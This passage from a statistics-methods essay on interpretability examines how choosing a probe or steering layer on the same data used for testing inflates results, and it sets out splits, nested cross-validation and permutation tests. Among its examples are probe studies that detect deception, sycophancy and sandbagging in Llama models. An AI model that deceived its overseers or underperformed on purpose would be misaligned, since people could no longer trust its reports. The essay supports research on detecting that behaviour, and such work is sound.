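Repeated runs did not solve the problem either. Carmichael chose each layer by the average score of seven probes and reported the average of the same seven. The probes started from different random weights but used the same text, so any chance peculiarities of that text affected all seven.

A separate test set provides better evidence. Across 12 models, the test scores differed from the original scores by 4.3% on average. The largest difference was 14.1%, in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the score fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Nine of the 12 scores were lower on the test set, as expected if selection had inflated the original scores. But selection is not the only possible explanation. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, at least nine of the 12 would be lower about 7% of the time. The test scores also came from only three probes per model and from different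 text.

| Data | Test examples | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease | 159 recordings from four people | 0.075 on average, 0.191 at most |
| Jeon and colleagues, motor imagery with four classes | 1,152 recordings | 0.016 on average, 0.042 at most |
| Jeon and colleagues, motor imagery with two classes | 2,600 recordings | 0.011 on average, 0.041 at most |
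| Acharya and colleagues, spelling | 800 examples per task | 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task |
| Carmichael, prediction errors | Not comparable | Less than 0.015 between the top three layers |

The amount of independent test data explains much of the spread. The Alzheimer's dataset has the fewest recordings, and its 159 recordings amount to fewer than 159 independent samples because recordings from the same person resemble each other. If one of the four people has an unusual brain signal that suits a particular stage, that stage has an advantage on about a quarter of the test data.

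The difference between validation and test data also matters. For Alzheimer's disease, the two sets of recordings came from different people, so the best stage for one group may not have been the best for the other. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the four-class motor imagery test also used new people, though only two, and its average penalty was just 0.016. However, the probes there were close to chance at every stage, so the stages differed little and a bad choice could lead to only a small penalty.

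For a language model and a few hundred varied prompts, the penalty is more likely to be near the spelling results than near 0.19. The EEG results are a better warning for small datasets, or for large ones built from a few templates.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Another well-known neuroscience study shows the risk of searching many sites for a signal. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error to a failure to correct for the number of comparisons. If each of 10,000 voxels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false positive, about ten will look significant by chance.

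The salmon problem is that an uncorrected search through many sites will find signals that do not exist. Double dipping, a related but distinct problem, exaggerates the size of any signal the search finds, real or not. Vul and colleagues, also in 2009, showed that such non-independent analyses had produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues looked for the equivalent of the salmon in language models, using networks with random weights. They probed each layer of BERT for the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews and compared the results with those from 20 randomly re-initialised copies of the network. Their p-value for a layer is

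p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (20 + 1)

Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. For parts of speech, tested on 500 sentences, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. A random network still passes on information about which words a text contains, and a probe can learn from that.

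This problem comes from the baseline rather than from selection, and more examples would not remove it, because random networks really do beat guessing. But it undermines the same kind of claim. If someone picked the best BERT layer for sentiment and wrote that the model had learned to represent sentiment there, they would be choosing among layers that had all failed this test.

The test has little power, though. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all of them. If a single random network matches it, the p-value rises to 0.095. The advantage over random networks grew in BERT's later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference in sentiment.

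The positive result for parts of speech is also less secure than it looks. A simple correction for testing 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.004, and reaching that value takes at least 239 random networks. The result does agree with earlier work on BERT, which also found the best accuracy for parts of speech in the middle layers.

Using only one random network is riskier still. Jeon and colleagues built two untrained versions of the same model, whose scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. The average difference is close to the mean penalty of 0.034 for choosing the stage on test data, so a comparison with one untrained copy can be wrong by about as much as the selection bias.

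### A layer chosen because the results were better

The choice of layer can affect a causal study even when no probe is involved. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant concepts, such as body positions during a question about probability. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly broke off, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of its responses, while each of four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

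The steering directions for Llama-3.3-70B came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of its 80 layers. But McKenzie and colleagues applied them at layer 33 and explain in a note that this "produced higher-quality results". Whether this choice biased the result depends on what they counted as quality and which responses they examined. If they had chosen the layer because the model recovered more often there, and had then calculated the 3.8% from the same responses, that figure would be inflated.

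Luck alone could not explain the gap between the models. With 4,877 responses, the standard error of the 3.8% rate is about 0.3 percentage points. Even if all 80 layers had the same true rate and the researchers had tested each on that many responses and reported the highest result, this would inflate the rate by about 0.7 points on average. The real uncertainty is larger, because the responses answer only 38 different prompts. However, we would expect a lucky result on those 38 to fall on held-out prompts, where the rate was 5.0%.

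The comparison between models is more open to question because the edits were made at different depths. Layer 33 is about 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B, whereas the smaller models were edited at 48% to 62% of depth. An earlier edit leaves more layers that could detect and correct the disturbance, so part of the difference may come from the layer rather than the model. Gemma-2-27B, the closest match at 48% of depth, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but only tests at matched depths could show how much it explains.

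## How can selection and testing be kept apart?

Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another avoids double dipping. Most studies use data to set the steering vector, the layer and the strength, so all three choices have to be kept separate from the test. Researchers also have to decide which examples count as separate, and what to do when there are too few to divide.

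### A split into four parts

Suppose a researcher has 600 prompts for testing a sentiment edit, written from 60 templates with 10 prompts each. A template is a sentence frame, such as a film review with gaps for the title and the adjectives. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the directions on 240 prompts from 24 templates, computing a steering vector at every layer.
2. Choose the layer on 120 prompts from 12 other templates, by applying each layer's vector and measuring the effect.
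3. Set the strength on 60 prompts from 6 more templates.
4. Write down the vector, layer, strength, token positions, outcome measure, controls and the rule for handling incoherent text. Nothing changes after this.
5. Run the edit once on the remaining 180 prompts, from 18 templates, and report the result.

The last 180 prompts are the confirmation set. The winning layer's score in step 2 will be too high on average, but this is acceptable because the researcher uses the score only to choose a layer. Steps 1 and 2 need different prompts because a vector may reflect chance features of the examples used to build it. Testing it on those same examples would favour the layers where it reflected those features most.

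Steps 2 and 3 are easier to merge. Searching layers and strengths together on all 180 prompts avoids judging every layer at a single strength, a weakness Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged in their sweep. The boundary before step 5 matters most. If the result is disappointing and the researcher tries another layer on the same 180 prompts, those prompts have become selection data, and the final estimate needs new prompts.

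All prompts from the same template have to stay in one part. If the researcher assigned prompts at random, about 58 of the 60 templates would have some prompts in the confirmation set and others outside it. A vector fitted to a template's quirks would then be tested on prompts with the same quirks.

### How much 180 prompts can show

If about half of the steered answers are positive, the standard error of that proportion is

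√(0.5 × 0.5 / 180) = 0.037

and the 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either way. This assumes 180 independent prompts. Prompts from one template share most of their words, so if the edit works on one of them, it will probably work on the others. For templates of m prompts whose outcomes correlate at ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 180 prompts are equivalent to about 64 independent ones. If all prompts from a template had the same outcome, they would be equivalent to only 18.

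| Part | Templates | Prompts | Standard error if independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the layer | 12 | 120 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Setting the strength | 6 | 60 | 0.065 | 0.108 |
| Confirmation | 18 | 180 | 0.037 | 0.062 |

Adding templates helps more than adding prompts to each template. With the same ρ, 180 prompts from 90 templates, with two prompts each, would be equivalent to 150 independent prompts. A simple way to get a valid standard error is to average the effect within each template and treat the 18 averages as the sample. Running every prompt both with and without the edit and analysing the difference also helps, since this removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

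Ignoring such groups can produce many false positives. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health studies in which each person contributes 8 to 30 recordings and the recordings contain no information about the person's health. A test that treated the recordings as independent gave a significant result in 70% to 80% of the simulated datasets, when 5% would be correct, and adding more people did not lower this rate.

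A milder form of the same problem occurs in probing studies. Sadeghi and Becker warn that their confidence intervals for truthfulness are too narrow, because TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question and the intervals treat those answers as independent. They use the intervals only to describe the curves, not to test hypotheses.

### Three safety behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio kept selection and testing apart in a study of deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose one layer for detecting each behaviour and a block of five layers for steering it, and made both choices on training data.

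For detection, they chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They divided the data into five parts, keeping matched examples together, and scored a difference-of-means probe on each part after fitting it on the other four. They did this at all 32 layers and took the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC.

For steering, they measured a causal effect instead. They showed the model a transcript, asked whether the behaviour was present, and recorded D, the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". The normalised indirect effect is

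NIE = (D_steered − D_off) / (D_on − D_off)

where D_off and D_on are the unsteered averages for transcripts without and with the behaviour, and D_steered is the average for transcripts without it under steering. A value of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgement all the way from one group to the other. They steered one layer at a time and picked the five neighbouring layers with the largest total.

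| Behaviour | Detection layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

The detection layer comes 10 layers after the end of the steering block for high stakes and 9 layers after it for sycophancy, so one layer could not have served for both detection and steering. The agreement for deception is less informative than it looks, because AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, and layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000. Slightly different data could have put the detection layer well outside the block.

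Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes and edits on held-out examples and on different kinds of datasets, such as dialogues in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Luck in the training data cannot inflate those results. They also reported results for all seven edit strengths from −2 to +2, so they did not have to tune the strength on the test data. Quoting only the largest of the seven effects would reintroduce selection bias.

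The study discloses one remaining bias toward the difference of means, because it chose the layers for that method and then tested directions from logistic regression and an attention probe at the same layers. On high-stakes conversations of a new kind, the NIE at strength +2 was 1.34 for the difference of means, 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for logistic regression. Some of the lead for the difference of means may come from the choice of layers. For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction had the best NIE results despite this disadvantage, so the bias cannot explain its lead.

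The selection step also tested a different edit from the final one. Bajwa and Poesio ranked single layers at strength +1, then steered a block of five layers at once. For sycophancy, steering the block at +1 gave an NIE of −0.53 on held-out examples, the opposite of the intended direction. The model's own replies did become highly sycophantic, but their coherence score fell to 2.88 out of 10. Steering all five layers at +1 was probably too strong. Testing whole blocks during selection would have revealed this before the final test.

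### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

With 100 prompts instead of 600, a four-way split would leave too few in each part. Nested cross-validation lets every prompt serve in both selection and testing, but never in the same round:

1. Divide the templates into five folds and set one aside.
2. Run a complete search on the other four. Fit vectors on some of their templates, score every layer and strength on the rest, and rotate until every template has been scored.
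3. Pick the layer and strength with the best average, and refit the vector on all four folds.
4. Test this edit on the fold that was set aside.
5. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the five results.

Each prompt is used for the search in four of the five rounds, so the search takes about four times as many steered runs as one sweep over the whole dataset.

The rounds may choose different layers. Suppose they give these results:

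| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 13 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Effect on the held-out fold | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The average, 0.13, estimates the effect to expect from running the whole search on a dataset of about this size, including the risk that the search picks a poor layer. It does not estimate the effect at layer 13 or any other single layer. Dropping the fifth round would raise the average to 0.155, but that would be selecting on the test results again. To choose a layer for later use, the researcher would run the search once more on all the data and report the resulting layer together with the 0.13 average and the layers chosen in the five rounds.

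The standard error calculated from the spread of the five results is too small, because any two rounds share most of their training data. Simplified versions, such as the one in the spelling study by Acharya and colleagues, also leak a little information between selection and testing.

Repeated half-splits are a simpler alternative. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the activations of four Polish language models distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones before the model answers a question about them. Two of the measures describe how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons. Brzezinka chose the better of these and the best layer on a random half of the names, scored them on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The average AUROC was between 0.928 and 0.970, compared with 0.946 to 0.984 when the same names were used for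 both selection and testing, so the signal in these models does not depend on a lucky choice of layer.

### Rerunning the search on shuffled labels

A permutation test asks how good a result the same search would find if the labels meant nothing. The test is only valid if it repeats every step that used the labels:

1. Run the full search on the real labels and record the best score, T.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle at every layer.
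3. Refit everything, choose the best layer again, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled best scores at least as high as T) / (B + 1).

The test thus compares the best score on the real labels with the best scores on shuffled labels. In Brzezinka's data, the 95th percentile of the shuffled best scores was between 0.70 and 0.74, depending on the model and the method. With 84 names, a search over all layers can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.70 on meaningless labels, a score that might be mistaken for a moderate signal. A single shuffle gave only 0.62 to 0.64, so one shuffled run can understate how high a score chance can produce.

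A common shortcut is to choose the best option first and shuffle the labels only for the winner. Alve tested this on simulated data with no real effect. With eight candidate models, the shortcut gave false positives in 24% of the datasets, compared with 4% when the choice was rerun after each shuffle. Each rate is based on only about 25 datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain. Rerunning the choice gave fewer false positives because it raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from 0.67 to 0.72, so a result had to score higher to count as significant.

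Bonferroni correction, the familiar alternative, requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, at any one layer when 32 layers are searched. It controls false positives however the layers are related, but it is too strict when they are similar. In the earlier case of probes tested on 100 balanced examples, where the standard error is 0.05, the best layer must reach an accuracy of about 0.65 to pass. If errors at different layers correlate at 0.9, only 5% of shuffled searches would produce a best score above about 0.61. The permutation test uses that lower threshold without requiring an estimate of the correlation, because each shuffle preserves the activations and their similarities.

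This is why all layers need the same shuffle. Separate shuffles would treat the layers as unrelated and push the threshold back up to about 0.65. For other rules, separate shuffles make the test too lenient. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), for example, places the start of a signal where five consecutive layers score above their thresholds. If each layer has a 5% chance of passing by luck, five given layers all pass about three times in ten million when the layers are independent, but 5% of the time when they always agree.

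Shuffling labels must also keep templates and pairs intact. Alve gives all recordings of one person the same shuffled label. When each pair contains one positive and one negative example, a researcher can swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this and reports a p-value only when the selection and evaluation data each have at least eight separate groups of pairs. A minimum makes sense because four pairs allow only 16 arrangements, so p could never fall below 1/16.

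*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the correction can change a conclusion. Researchers often measure the similarity of two networks by their most similar pair of layers, one from each network. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 32-layer models offer 1,024, so deeper models can look more alike by chance. Gröger and colleagues compared each best score with the best scores from shuffled data, and also corrected for the width of the networks. Most of the reported convergence on global measures of similarity disappeared, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours remained.

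For linear probes, computing time is a weak reason to skip the test. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels, so each new shuffle of the labels requires one multiplication instead of a new fit. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers, with 1,000 texts in each of two groups, take seconds on a laptop.

The test takes much more computation for steering, because for each shuffle the researcher has to rebuild the vectors from the shuffled labels, scale them to the length of the real ones and repeat the sweep. With 110 combinations of layer and strength, 99 shuffles take 10,890 steered runs. A confirmation set is usually the better choice, because the layer is fixed before the set is used and an ordinary significance test is therefore valid.

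A small p-value shows only that the search found a larger effect than chance would explain. It does not correct the size of the reported effect or show that the chosen layer is better than its neighbours.

### Controls with the same freedom

If a researcher searches 32 layers for the best place to add a sentiment vector, a random direction is a fair control only if it gets the same search. The researcher should use the selection data to find the best layer for each random direction, then compare the random directions with the sentiment vector on the confirmation set.

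Competing methods should be tuned in the same way. In the study of safety behaviours, this would mean choosing steering layers separately for logistic regression and the attention probe. The number of steering strengths tested during tuning should also be the same for each method. Fresh test data prevents lucky results in a longer search from inflating the final score, but a method tuned over 50 settings may still end up with a better one than a method tuned over five.

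One random control is not enough. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a method that switches off attention heads to make a model less biased. Alam measured the share of answers that favoured one social group over another when the question gave no reason to, and compared the selected heads with ten random sets from the same layers. The rate for the random sets ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. In one model, the rate was 0.762 with no heads switched off. Compared only with the random set at 1.000, a useless selection that left the rate at 0.762 could have seemed to lower it by 24 percentage points.

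Alam also included a positive control, an edit that should have a visible effect if the method works. Fair answers here were refusals to choose a group, and switching off the heads that scored highest for them reliably eliminated these refusals. The experiment could therefore detect an effect, so a lack of sensitivity does not explain why editing the selected heads failed to reduce bias.

Broken text also has to be treated the same way for every method. In one of Alam's tests, 31% of the answers could not be classified, and the biased share of the rest fell by 12.7 percentage points. Alam excluded the test because the apparent improvement came from damage to the model. The plan should include a rule for such cases, because a researcher who sees the results first may apply it more readily to a rival method.

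### Fixing the plan and testing it elsewhere

Choices other than the layer can also produce a good score by luck. Brzezinka's measures of concentration clip the most extreme activations at a chosen percentile. In the smallest model, the 99th percentile gave the best results of four settings. With the 95th percentile, the score at the reported layer fell from 0.944 to 0.509, about chance, although other layers still reached 0.910. The permutation test repeated the choice of layer and measure but not the choice of percentile. Brzezinka reports this comparison and concludes that the general signal is robust but the values at particular layers are not.

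No test can correct for choices it does not repeat, including informal ones made while looking at early results. Alve names two remedies, preregistration and new participants. Preregistration means writing down the outcome, the selection rule and the criterion for success before seeing the data. In a steering study, the selection rule might be to choose the layer with the largest average effect over five steering strengths, among layers where at least 95% of outputs are coherent.

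Preregistering a test can reveal that a claim lacks enough support, as it did for Acharya and colleagues. In their main experiment, putting a question before a word made the word's last letter easier to read from its tokens in all 16 models. They then preregistered a follow-up with a better comparison. Their plan required an advantage in at least 12 models, but only 11 showed it. Changing the words before the target from "The word" to "In the word" also had a larger effect than the plan allowed, so they dropped the claim that the model was anticipating the question.

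A preregistered criterion can still be too easy to meet. Wang and colleagues, for example, set a rule that counted either of two results as dissociation, which gave their hypothesis two chances to succeed.

A small test of deception probes shows how to set a plan before testing when the choice concerns tokens instead of layers. The researcher had trained probes on role-play dialogues and applied them to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The researcher wanted to know whether rewriting the answers in a fixed template would affect a probe that averages activations over the whole answer differently from one that averages them over the last few tokens. The researcher used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose a window of four tokens, committed to a single outcome measure, and then ran the test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

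On 912 answers, the template raised AUROC by 0.207 for the whole-answer probe and lowered it by 0.192 for the four-token probe. The difference was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher later corrected an error in the code that built the training dialogues, and reported the new difference of 0.395 as a separate check alongside the planned result. The choice of window could not have benefited from chance results specific to the second model. But both models come from the same family and were run on the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence about other models or texts.

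When testing the same model on a new dataset, the researcher can keep the vector, layer and strength fixed and test them directly. In a new model, the old vector has no meaning and the best depth may differ, so it makes more sense to fix the selection procedure and run it on new selection data. A successful replication then supports the procedure, but it supports a claim about location only if the chosen depths agree across the models.

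It also helps to publish the effect at every layer and label the curve with the data used to produce it. The peak of a curve drawn from selection data will be too high, so the confirmed effect can appear beside it as a separate point. If the plan includes the neighbouring layers, the researcher can test them on the confirmation set too. Effects of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.12 at layers 13 to 15 would support a claim about a region. An effect of 0.13 at layer 14 between neighbours at 0.02 would need an explanation or a replication, because the residual stream usually changes little from one layer to the next.

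### What a split costs and what it cannot repair

Splitting the data makes the final estimate less precise. With all 600 prompts in the final test, the standard error would be 0.020 instead of 0.037. If layers' errors correlate at 0.9, using all 600 for both selection and testing would inflate the estimate by only 0.013, according to the formula for the best of 32 layers. That estimate would then typically be closer to the truth than the one from split data.

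This is a good argument against small confirmation sets, but a weaker one for reusing data. Combining many studies cancels out random error but not this inflation, because the inflation is always upward. It reaches 0.042 if the errors are independent, and researchers rarely know in advance how correlated the errors are. Nested cross-validation avoids most of the loss, because every prompt contributes to the final test.

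Depth profiles may often be smooth enough that the bias from choosing and testing a layer on the same data is too small to matter. In the spelling study by Acharya and colleagues, the bias was at most 0.019, but they know this only because they also chose layers on held-out data. When the profile is smooth, keeping selection separate loses little, since any layer near the peak will do almost as well. There is then also little reason to claim that one particular layer is special.

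A more serious limitation is that splitting the data cannot correct a wrong selection criterion, and even a causal criterion can be wrong. Bajwa and Poesio chose their steering layers by how an edit changes the model's judgement of a transcript, not by how it changes the model's writing. On the new high-stakes conversations, steering moved the judgement by more than the full difference between the two groups (an NIE of 1.34), but the rated urgency of the model's replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. A researcher who wants to change the replies has to choose layers by their effect on replies.
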